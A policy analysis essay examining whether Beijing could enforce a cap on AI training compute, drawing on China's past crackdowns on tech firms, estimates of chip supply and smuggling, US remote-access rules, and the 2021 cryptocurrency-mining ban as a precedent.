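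That December an industry alliance under CAICT published similar commitments from 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. CnAISDA reissued them in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. DeepSeek did not sign this version, and it doesn't seem to have given a public reason or suffered for its absence. It was probably China's most admired AI company at the time. If CAICT couldn't get it to sign a mild promise, or didn't try very hard, the alliance is unlikely to discipline anyone over a more demanding one.

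AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy elsewhere too. The closest Chinese equivalent of what the commitments required was a risk framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed. The December 2024 promises are harder to judge because they mostly concern companies' internal practices.

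### Leaning on a company

Formal AI rules are only part of the state's power over companies. Between 2020 and 2022, the leadership acted against the country's richest technology firms, often before any court or published rule required it to.

The first target was Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma had built out of Alibaba. In October 2020 Ma gave a speech in Shanghai mocking financial regulators. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing, which was due on 5 November and would have been the largest in history. Ma largely disappeared from public view for months and later gave up control of the company. The case shows that Beijing can make a famous company cancel something at two days' notice.

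The case of Didi, a ride-hailing company, is closer to what enforcing an AI limit would require. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reportedly suggested that Didi delay its New York listing until it had checked its data security. Didi listed anyway on 30 June 2021. The CAC announced an investigation two days later, then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app and sent in a team that included the police and the Ministry of State Security. In July 2022 it fined the company 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and published an account of what Didi had collected, including the number of screenshots taken from passengers' phones.

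The Chinese state can get inside a technology company's systems and count what it finds there, as it did at Didi. But that investigation took a year, and a large training run can be over in 100 days. Didi had also ignored a hint from the CAC shortly before the investigation began. Its managers seem to have bet that the CAC wouldn't dare to act, or that they could apologise afterwards. An AI company that expected a breakthrough soon might make the same bet, although it would know what happened to Didi.

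In a third case, the government restricted a whole industry. On 24 July 2021 the party and the State Council published rules that banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects. Tutoring firms could no longer raise money on the stock market or teach at weekends. New Oriental, one of the largest, dismissed 60,000 people that year. By late 2022 the number of tutoring centres had fallen by 96%, from about 124,000 to fewer than 5,000, according to the education ministry.

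Tutoring itself didn't fall by anywhere near 96%. University entrance still depended on an exam, so parents still wanted help, and many teachers needed the work. Lessons moved to flats and cafés, often at higher prices. By September 2021 the education ministry was already warning about tutors who posed as live-in housekeepers. Two years later it introduced new penalties, which suggests the ban hadn't worked. Officials met their target for centres, but nobody could count the lessons that were still being taught.

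How well the tutoring comparison applies to AI depends on what the state is trying to stop. Tutoring needs little equipment, and millions of anxious parents had reason to help hide it. A frontier training run has no such support and needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and staff who know what they are working on, so a company like Alibaba would find it much harder to conceal. Research on better training methods is more like tutoring, since a few people can do a fair amount of it with modest equipment. If a pause covered research as well as large runs, official figures might look as good as the ministry's 96% even while some research continued in secret.

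The state also restricts the travel of people who work in AI. In early 2025 American newspapers reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek staff had been made to hand in their passports. The Chinese founders of Manus, which makes AI agents, had moved the company to Singapore before Meta announced at the end of 2025 that it was buying it, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Beijing opened a review, reportedly kept the founders from leaving China during it, and had the purchase reversed in 2026.

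The Manus case shows that a company based abroad is still within Beijing's reach if its founders have family, property or reasons to visit in China. That weakens the objection that the best people would leave if China limited AI development. But Beijing learned of Meta's deal with Manus because Meta announced it, and it intervened to keep Chinese technology under Chinese control, a goal most officials would support. The export licensing that MOFCOM and the science ministry drafted in October would give the state another power over companies, which Colville thinks it could use to delay or block releases of the best open-source models. So far the state has mostly used such powers to protect China's position in technology, and an order to develop less would use them against that aim.

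### What the laboratories have on their side

AI companies have more protection than tutoring companies did. Xi showed this in February 2025 by inviting Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, to a meeting with private entrepreneurs in Beijing. DeepSeek had just alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model. Jack Ma also attended, which most observers took as a sign that the crackdown on tech companies was over.

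The laboratories also depend on people who are hard to replace. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it became famous. A government that punishes such a team can stop its work, but can't easily get the same work from another team later. The travel limits suggest that officials know how scarce these people are. This scarcity makes the leadership reluctant to break up a laboratory, but it is less of an obstacle to keeping the team together and ordering it to work on something else.

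Local governments also have money and reputation at stake. In March 2025, Zhipu, a Beijing company, announced investments from state-backed funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. If the central government then told Zhipu to stop training larger models, those three cities would have a reason to ask for an exemption, or at least to delay reporting a violation.

The central government's own targets also favour growth. The NDRC said in July that the AI industry was growing by more than 30% a year, according to China Daily's *AI Trumpeted as Powerhouse of China's Economic Development* (2026). Official figures in Rai's *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (2026) put the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. At the November press conference where Wang promised a law, a colleague said that emerging "pillar" industries should double their output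 to over 10 trillion yuan by 2030. Wang spent part of the event promoting AI in mines, factories and hospitals, as IT之家's *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警* ("NDRC: strengthen monitoring and early warning of AI job-replacement risks") reported. In October the party and the cabinet had called for AI breakthroughs and more computing power in the same guidelines that asked for risk-warning and emergency-response systems, according to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. A provincial official would probably conclude from all this that he'd get more credit for building a data centre than for cancelling a training run.

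Most of these protections existed in 2020, but they didn't save Ant. Alibaba was then the pride of Hangzhou and of Chinese business, employed many of the country's best engineers and mattered a great deal to growth, but the leadership still fined it 18.2 billion yuan in 2021. The companies' importance does seem to have affected how long the pressure lasted. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes Chinese technology regulation as a cycle: agencies hold back while the leadership favours an industry, compete to show zeal once the leadership turns against it, and ease off when the damage to the economy becomes clear. By the spring of 2022, with growth weak and technology shares far below their peak, the Politburo was again promising to support the platform companies.

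A cap on training compute would have to survive that stage of the cycle. It would also affect all the leading laboratories at once, so their owners, investors and host cities would all ask for relief at the same time. Some relief would be easy to grant, because most AI products don't need frontier training. The NDRC could keep promoting AI in mines and factories with existing models, so a compute cap would disrupt its work much less than a pause on all development would.

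## What Beijing can see of the computing power its companies use

To enforce a cap on training compute, Beijing would need a count of the AI chips that Chinese companies use and a record of what the chips are running. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that the companies have the computing power of about 2.8 million H100s, a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. An analyst reached this figure by adding up the chips that companies get through every route, and was 90% confident that the true figure was between 1.8 and 4.8 million. A colleague independently reached nearly the same number by working backwards from the computing power that China's models need.

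Officials in Beijing should be able to learn more about companies' computing power than a newsletter can, because they run the customs service, control the power grid and can order companies to answer questions. How much they could find out depends on where the chips came from and where they are now.

### One training run among 2.8 million chips

Suppose the cap were 10^26 operations, the threshold in the draft export rules. A company would need about 29,000 chips like those in the earlier example to finish a run of that size in 100 days, if each chip ran at 40% of its peak of 10^15 operations a second. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, the run would need about 40 megawatts.

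No Chinese company is known to have trained a model that large. ChinaTalk (2026), citing the research group Epoch AI, reported in October that the largest Chinese runs were about 2 × 10^25 operations. A run of that size needs a fifth of the chips and power that the larger model would.

| Training run | Chips for 100 days | Power | If split equally among ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | About 29,000 | 40 MW | 2,900 chips and 4 MW each |
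| 2 × 10^25 operations | About 5,800 | 8 MW | 580 chips and 0.8 MW each |

The larger run, of 10^26 operations, would use about 1% of China's estimated supply, and the smaller one about 0.2%. A national count that missed a tenth of the chips would leave out enough for nine of the larger runs.

The larger run would be hard to hide in a single building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is so large. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A one-megawatt site has the same kind of chillers on its roof as a hospital or a hotel. The smaller run, at 8 megawatts, might escape satellite detection even in a single building.

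Splitting a run would do less to hide it from Beijing. Chinese rules require an energy review for construction projects expected to use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, about what 400 of these chips would use running all year. Even the 580-chip sites in the table would exceed that threshold. But local governments carry out many of these reviews. Ten counties might each approve a modest data centre without knowing about the other nine, and someone at a higher level of government would have to work out that all ten were part of one training run.

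Splitting a training run across sites can also slow it down, because the chips have to keep exchanging results as the model learns, and long-distance links are slower than cables inside a building. Engineers can make the chips exchange results less often, but this usually makes training somewhat less efficient. Every extra site also needs its own power contract and staff, so more people know about it.

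A company could also train for longer, reaching 10^26 operations by running 5,800 chips for 500 days, with a cluster that never looked big enough to break the rule. Regulators would need to add up operations over the whole life of a model, which they can't do by counting chips once.

### Records inside China

China's supply of computing power falls into five parts. The first, state-registered data centres, overlaps with the others because these centres contain both imported and Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's figures leave about 1.9 million H100-equivalents for Chinese-made chips and capacity rented abroad combined.

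| Part of the supply | Rough size in H100-equivalents | What officials could check | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-registered data centres | Included in the other rows | Approvals, tenders, computing-network listings | What a busy chip is doing |
| Company clusters of legally imported chips | 460,000 | Customs entries, power bills | A company's in-house training |
| Chinese-made chips | Part of about 1.9 million | Manufacturers' delivery lists | Resale and use |
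| Smuggled chips | 450,000 to 660,000 | Some customs entries, power bills | Owners and addresses |
| Capacity rented abroad | Part of about 1.9 million | Payments, companies' own answers | The chips, their power use and their work |

Beijing probably knows most about the data centres it helped to plan. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, launched in 2022, steers new data centres towards eight hub regions. Many of the centres built since then have stood partly idle. In July 2025 Reuters reported that the NDRC had begun a nationwide review of the sector, and that MIIT was working with the three state telecoms companies on a network to sell spare capacity. To sell capacity, an operator has to list its chips and when they are free, so the network could also serve as an inventory. But a company training a model in secret has no spare capacity to sell, and could stay off the network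 or list its chips as busy.

State funding gives officials another way to find out which chips a site contains. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign ones. Officials can't enforce that order without equipment lists, and an AI regulator could ask for the same lists.

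Public tenders are less helpful. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million and were bundled into contracts worth many millions, so an official would have had to read the contracts line by line to notice them. Private companies, which own most of the chips that matter for frontier AI, don't have to publish tenders.

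For private clusters, officials could start with customs records. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers legally imported about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, weakened chips designed for the Chinese market. Customs officers would know who imported them, but not necessarily which building they ended up in.

Electricity records would help Beijing find large training clusters, because state companies run China's grid and a cluster in training draws a high, steady load day and night. Telephone exchanges, cold stores and aluminium smelters do too. Koopmanschap and Barten think a utility would notice a constant 10-megawatt load but couldn't tell from its size that the customer was doing AI work. Chinese officials have used electricity records against cryptocurrency miners, whose machines have a similar load. Limits on AI training would be harder to enforce this way, because a busy data centre might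 be answering customers' questions, which would stay legal, instead of training a model.

Officials would need records from inside the data centre to tell the two apart. A cloud company bills its customers, so it knows how many chips each one rented and for how long. The Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to verify customers' identities and keep network logs for at least six months. If a start-up rented 6,000 chips from Tencent for three months, Beijing could find out by asking Tencent.

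Beijing would find it much harder to learn what Tencent did with its own chips. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance all run cloud businesses as well as developing models, so a team at one of them can train on the company's own machines without billing, or being billed by, an outside company. Inspectors could demand the training logs and rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match, which is one of the checks that Koopmanschap and Barten list. But people with the skills to do this could earn much more at Alibaba.

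Chinese-made chips ought to be the easiest to count, because so few companies make them. Huawei reportedly produced 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Chinese buyers legally received about a million chips from Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Beijing could ask Huawei for a list of every customer, which would give inspectors a starting point, though the list would go out of date as customers resold chips.

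### The grey market

Smuggled chips are harder to count because sellers deliberately obscure the records. The United States has banned sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025).

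Part of the evidence in CNAS (2025) comes from a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for banned chips. Sellers who gave their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied around 100,000 H100s in total. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers might exaggerate their stock, and two sellers might advertise the same chips.

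Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the size of the trade using evidence from both the export side and the Chinese side. On the export side, Epoch collected alleged diversions of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It discounted them for allegations that might be false, then scaled them up on the assumption that investigators and journalists catch about a quarter of the trade. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each might handle. The combined median was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much of the trade goes undetected. Epoch based its assumed detection rate partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

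SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. The article says this could mean 1.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. A B200 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, so the total would be far above Epoch's range. SemiAnalysis's estimate may include 2026, which Epoch's does not, but the firm hasn't said how many chips it counted. I put more weight on Epoch's estimate because its assumptions are public.

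American prosecutions give these estimates some firmer support. In October 2025 Hao Global and its owner, a Houston businessman, pleaded guilty in a case over at least $160 million of Nvidia chips that they had exported or tried to export. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that more than $50 million of the funding came by wire from China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in South-East Asia. The prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of these servers went on to China, and that the defendants used substitute servers and switched labels to fool auditors. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported in October that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's precautions against smuggling.

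Buyers of smuggled chips have reasons to hide them from both the American and Chinese governments. The American government can blacklist a buyer and prosecute its suppliers, and Nvidia sometimes checks where its products go. Epoch mentions a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company that was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff. The buyer may also have avoided Chinese import duty, or bought American chips after Chinese officials told it to buy Huawei's.

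An accurate chip register would therefore be dangerous for such a company, particularly if Beijing had promised to share it with Washington. Beijing could offer an amnesty, under which companies that registered within 60 days would face no penalty and their names would stay in China. That would probably get a lot of chips registered, but it would also make the register much less useful for reassuring another government.

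### Ignorance or tolerance

Beijing certainly knows that the trade exists. Epoch notes that selling these chips isn't illegal within China. Reporters for GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) met middlemen who connected buyers with suppliers, and independent shops that repaired banned chips. They concluded that inside China "it's just a market".

Some of the trade may have passed through Chinese customs. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch thinks smuggling could explain the difference of about $3 billion. If so, smugglers hid the servers from Malaysian officials but declared them on arrival in China.

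Local governments seem to have known too. In July 2025 Bloomberg reporters went through investment approvals, tenders and company filings and found plans for data centres in China's western deserts that would use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The plans don't prove that the chips arrived, but the companies were apparently comfortable telling officials which banned chips they meant to buy.

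Beijing therefore mostly tolerated the trade, at least until 2025, but it may not know where the chips are. A customs officer sees a shipment but doesn't follow it to a data centre, and a county official who approved a plan may never check what was delivered. Because officials had so little interest in stopping the trade, nobody had much reason to combine these records.

Beijing has since become more selective about what it tolerates. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that customs had sent teams to major ports to check chip shipments, first for products Nvidia made for China and then for smuggled high-end chips as well. In January 2026 customs told agents that the H200, a more powerful chip that Washington had just cleared for sale, could not enter the country. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them to buy H200s only when necessary, according to TradingPedia's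 *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million H200s, at about $27,000 each.

By November, Bessent was describing a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Beijing's order may not fully explain this, because American conditions also made shipments difficult. Beijing granted exceptions to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent during 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Still, Chinese companies wanted about $54 billion of chips and seem mostly to have gone without them, and Beijing's order is the closest it has come to limiting its own companies' computing power.

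The H200 order was easier to enforce than a compute cap would be. Nvidia was the only maker, and the legal shipments had to pass through customs. Officials were also trying to help Huawei, so they had support from a domestic industry. A compute cap would apply to millions of chips already in the country, including Huawei's. Even by Epoch's lowest estimate, there are enough smuggled chips for ten runs of 10^26 operations each.

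### Chips in other countries

A Chinese company that can't buy the best chips at home can rent them abroad. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers there. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, which could complete a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations in about eight months.

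Until recently, it appeared to be legal for Chinese companies to use Nvidia chips abroad remotely. American controls covered where a chip went, so Nvidia's chips could sit in the Malaysian state of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", as the investor Stephen Wu wrote in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said that Moonshot had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

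Published models offer a few clues about this kind of training. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the parameters of open-weight models from several Chinese companies. DePue found signs that Moonshot and DeepSeek had trained recent models on Blackwell chips, which Washington bans from sale to China. The method identifies the type of chip but can't show whether it was in Shanghai or Johor, and it works only if the company publishes the model.

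Chinese officials can't read the meters at a data centre in Johor, and chips that never enter China don't appear in Chinese customs records. Officials could look for large payments to foreign data centres, but a Singapore subsidiary might pay with money it already held abroad. MOFCOM's interim registration system, in force since October, covers companies that send listed AI technology abroad, so some of these projects might have to register. Otherwise Beijing would have to ask the company. It has plenty of power to punish a false answer, as its treatment of Manus suggests, but little evidence to check an answer against.

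On 16 November 2026 the US government moved to close this route with a rule that took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies headquartered in China access to a "significant" amount of computing power. Data centres already serving such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion.

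The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip capacity. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the assumptions above, 750 chips would take about two years to complete a run of 2 × 10^25 operations, and more than ten years for 10^26. A company can't avoid the threshold just by spreading its work over several connected sites, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

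Under a US rule, exporters must obtain records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including checks for indirect ownership by Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf. Malaysia has announced that its data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

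The licence requirement has weak points. It doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users, so a company could rent chips for recommendations and use some of them for training. The rule's legal basis may also be open to challenge. The bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now claims that its 2023 rules already covered renting to Chinese companies, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with some sarcasm. As of early December, the rule was too new for anyone to know how well it worked.

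If the measure does work, it could make a Chinese compute cap easier to enforce, even though Washington wrote it to slow China down. Companies that lose access to chips they rent abroad would have to do more of their training in China, where Beijing has meters and inspectors. Some would presumably also buy more smuggled chips, which would make the domestic count less accurate.

### When China makes its own chips

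Much of what outsiders know about China's computing power comes from its dependence on foreign suppliers. Nvidia and its American rival AMD publish accounts, and ChinaTalk is most confident in the part of its estimate that covers legal imports. Nearly all advanced AI chips also pass through a few companies, especially the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them.

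Chinese developers still depend heavily on those suppliers. Of 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Training on Chinese chips can take more time and engineering, though Huawei says its next chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

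But the outside count can become unreliable even if Huawei doesn't catch up with Nvidia. A run of 10^26 operations needs only 29,000 chips like those in the example. If an Ascend 910B does a third as much work as one of those, Huawei's reported 2024 output would be enough for two such runs.

A domestic chip industry would make it easier for Beijing to count the chips its companies use, because it could get production figures and customer lists straight from the manufacturers. Foreign analysts would lose the sales accounts, shipping records and court cases they rely on now. They could still estimate output from China's imports of memory chips and chipmaking machines, until China learned to make those as well.

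## The 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining as a test of shutting down computing

In 2021 China ordered cryptocurrency miners to switch off their computers. Miners of Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, run computers that compete to guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle. About every ten minutes one computer guesses right, and its owner receives new bitcoins. A miner's share of the winnings depends on his hashrate, the number of guesses his computers make each second, and his profit depends heavily on what he pays for electricity.

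Before the ban, China had more of the world's hashrate than any other country. A large mine looks a lot like an AI data centre, since both are buildings full of specialised chips that draw power day and night.

### From a sentence in Beijing to a power cut in Sichuan

Beijing had been half-hearted about restricting mining until then. Regulators restricted cryptocurrency trading in 2017, and in 2019 the NDRC proposed listing mining among the industries to be eliminated, then left it off the final list. Some local governments meanwhile offered miners tax breaks and cheap power. Concerns about coal helped change the leadership's mind. According to Bloomberg's *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021), officials concluded that cryptocurrency mining was driving up demand for coal and encouraging illegal coal extraction, which endangered lives and Xi's climate goals.

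The central order was very short. On 21 May 2021, Vice Premier Liu He chaired a meeting of the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee. The official summary, gov.cn's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), is mostly about banks and markets, with only a few words on the need to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin".

The provinces worked out the details. Inner Mongolia had already promised in March, after missing its energy targets, to close its mines by the end of April. In May it opened a hotline for reporting any that were left. On 9 June, officials in Changji, a prefecture in Xinjiang, told the managers of an industrial park to shut down its mines by 2 p.m. that day, according to The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021). Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, reported that Qinghai halted mining across the province the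 same day.

Sichuan's order, on 18 June, was more telling, because many of its mines ran on hydropower and closing them would save little coal. The provincial planning commission and energy bureau gave electricity companies two days to find the mines and cut them off. Verdict reported that the companies had to investigate their own customers and disconnect any they suspected, while officials monitored daily electricity use. The order named 26 suspected mines, and at least one, Heishui Kedi Big Data Tech, had a name that suggested a different business, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down*. Events moved so fast that when Caixin Global (2021) contacted the energy bureau that Friday, the bureau was still checking whether the documents circulating online were authentic.

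This method avoided the problem of county officials phoning a manager and recording whatever he told them. A state-owned electricity company can measure power use with its own meter and cut off the supply itself, without the county's help.

National rules followed on 24 September, in two notices. In one, the central bank and nine other bodies declared all business involving virtual currencies illegal, including services that foreign exchanges offered to Chinese residents, as Xinhua's *China to tighten rules on virtual currency trading, speculation* (2021) reported. That made it harder for miners to sell their coins. In the other, the NDRC and ten other bodies prohibited new mines, told local governments to wind down existing ones, and barred power generators from supplying them. They also added the ban on new mines to the criteria by which superiors assess local governments' energy saving,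 according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

During the wind-down, mines had to pay an electricity surcharge of at least 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Sichuan set its surcharge at 2 yuan. Businesses there normally paid 0.6 to 0.8 yuan, so a mine's electricity bill would roughly quadruple. In 2022 Shanghai's industry and planning authorities told data-centre operators to search their premises for mining and sign a pledge not to allow it. An operator that broke the pledge could face higher electricity prices and a mark on its credit record.

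Courts made mining riskier still by refusing to enforce mining contracts, which left miners little legal recourse if a host cut them off. In one case that the Supreme People's Court published as a model, a company sued its host in Beijing for 5.3 million yuan of mining income lost to power failures. The court held the contract void and awarded nothing.

The best-known official punished was Xiao Yi, the former party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province. He gave subsidies and cheap power to a company that ran more than 160,000 mining machines and reportedly used about a tenth of the city's electricity. He had officials falsify statistics and reclassify the power use to hide it. The party expelled him in November 2021, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. The bribes came to about 125 million yuan, so other officials might have concluded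 that allowing mining was safe enough if they didn't take money for it. The case also shows that electricity records are not a reliable way to detect mining if the local party secretary is willing to have them falsified.

### How much mining stopped

The best evidence comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) showed that China's share of the world's hashrate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, so much of the decline came before the ban. According to CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022), the share was 34.3% in June 2021 and zero in July and August. In September it was back above 22%.

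| Month | China's share of world hashrate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| June 2021 | 34.3% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

Cambridge's estimate of zero mining in China is almost certainly wrong. Most miners join a pool, which combines its members' guesses and shares out the winnings. A few pools tell Cambridge which countries their members' internet addresses are in, and Cambridge assumes that the rest of the world's miners are spread out the same way. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* puts these pools' share at 32% to 38% of the world's hashrate. A miner in Sichuan who connects through a server in Germany counts as German.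 Cambridge's map gave Germany about 3% of world mining in early 2022, although the researchers knew of no significant mines there.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) points out that nobody could have built hidden mines on that scale in a month. It says many Chinese miners more likely kept mining through the summer behind foreign servers, then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones, which are faster and so reduce their losses.

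The network's totals also suggest that some Chinese mining continued in disguise. Cambridge's figures imply that the whole network averaged about 120 exahashes (120 billion billion guesses) a second in both June and August 2021. If China's share had fallen from 34.3% of the network to nothing, miners elsewhere would have had to add about 41 exahashes a second in those two months. American miners added about 17. Machines shipped to Kazakhstan and other countries would account for some of the rest, but disguised machines in China probably account for some too.

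Still, the ban shut down a great deal of computing within about five weeks, although miners hid much of what was left. Anyone can estimate the network's total hashrate from how quickly it solves puzzles, and miners can't disguise that by using a foreign server. The total fell to about 57 exahashes a second on 27 June, around 70% below the level before the ban. It had almost fully recovered by the end of December, largely because of growth outside China.

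The later figures come from Hashrate Index, owned by Luxor, which sells services to miners. Hashrate Index combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the spread of mining software, so its figures don't directly continue Cambridge's series. Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China at 14.1% in late 2025, third behind the United States and Russia.

Although China's share of mining shrank, its illegal miners may have been making nearly as many guesses by late 2025 as all the world's miners made before the ban. China's 14.1% came to about 145 exahashes a second, and Cambridge's figures imply a world total of about 149 in January 2021. Newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity, so the miners' power use will have grown much less, if it grew at all.

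Enforcement seems to have picked up again around then. In October 2025 Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reported anonymous claims, which it couldn't confirm, that police had raided mines in Xinjiang and seized hundreds of thousands of machines. In late November the People's Bank of China gathered 13 bodies, including the police and the NDRC, to coordinate action against speculation in virtual currencies, according to the bank's *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading* (2025).

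In December an industry executive, Jack Kong, claimed that at least 400,000 machines in China had shut down. MEXC's *Apakah 'tindakan keras' penambangan terbaru China hanya banyak FUD?*, an Indonesian market commentary, casts doubt on this, reporting that North American pools lost about twice as much hashrate as Chinese ones that week and that most pools had nearly recovered by 18 December. Some miners may have turned their machines off only until the inspectors left.

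In the latest estimate, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, Philpot (2026) put China at 12.2% of the world's hashrate, or about 115 exahashes a second, and said that enforcement in Xinjiang was still gradually reducing hidden mining. China's estimated hashrate fell by about 17% between late 2025 and March 2026, while the world total fell by only about 3%, which gives some support to the idea that enforcement had an effect. From March to June, China's hashrate fell by 4%, less than the world total, so the low price of bitcoin is enough to explain that decline. These are rounded figures from a model, and I wouldn't put much weight on any single quarter.

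### Why the miners came back

Much of the answer is electricity that nobody else can use. Dams in Sichuan and power stations in Xinjiang can produce more than the grid can carry to distant cities, and a miner may be the only buyer for a remote dam's surplus. If the dam's owner runs a cable straight to the mine, the grid company can't meter the power or cut it off, so the measure that worked so well in June 2021 doesn't work there.

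Miners also had plenty of suitable buildings. Reuters reported in November 2025 that they were using an excess of data centres in provinces with cheap power. A local government that had paid for one of these centres would rather rent it out than leave it empty, and may not look closely at what a self-described cloud business does there. Mining machines were easy to get because Beijing had banned mining without closing the companies that make the equipment. Reuters found that one of the largest, Canaan, made about 30% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from less than 3% in 2022.

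Some of the miners worked for the state. In November 2021, NDRC spokeswoman Meng Wei said the agency would concentrate on industrial-scale mining and on mining by state-owned bodies (Ouyang, 2021, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*). *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China* (Morris, 2022) described checks on public institutions that received subsidised electricity. It also described miners' use of off-grid power and disguised connections.

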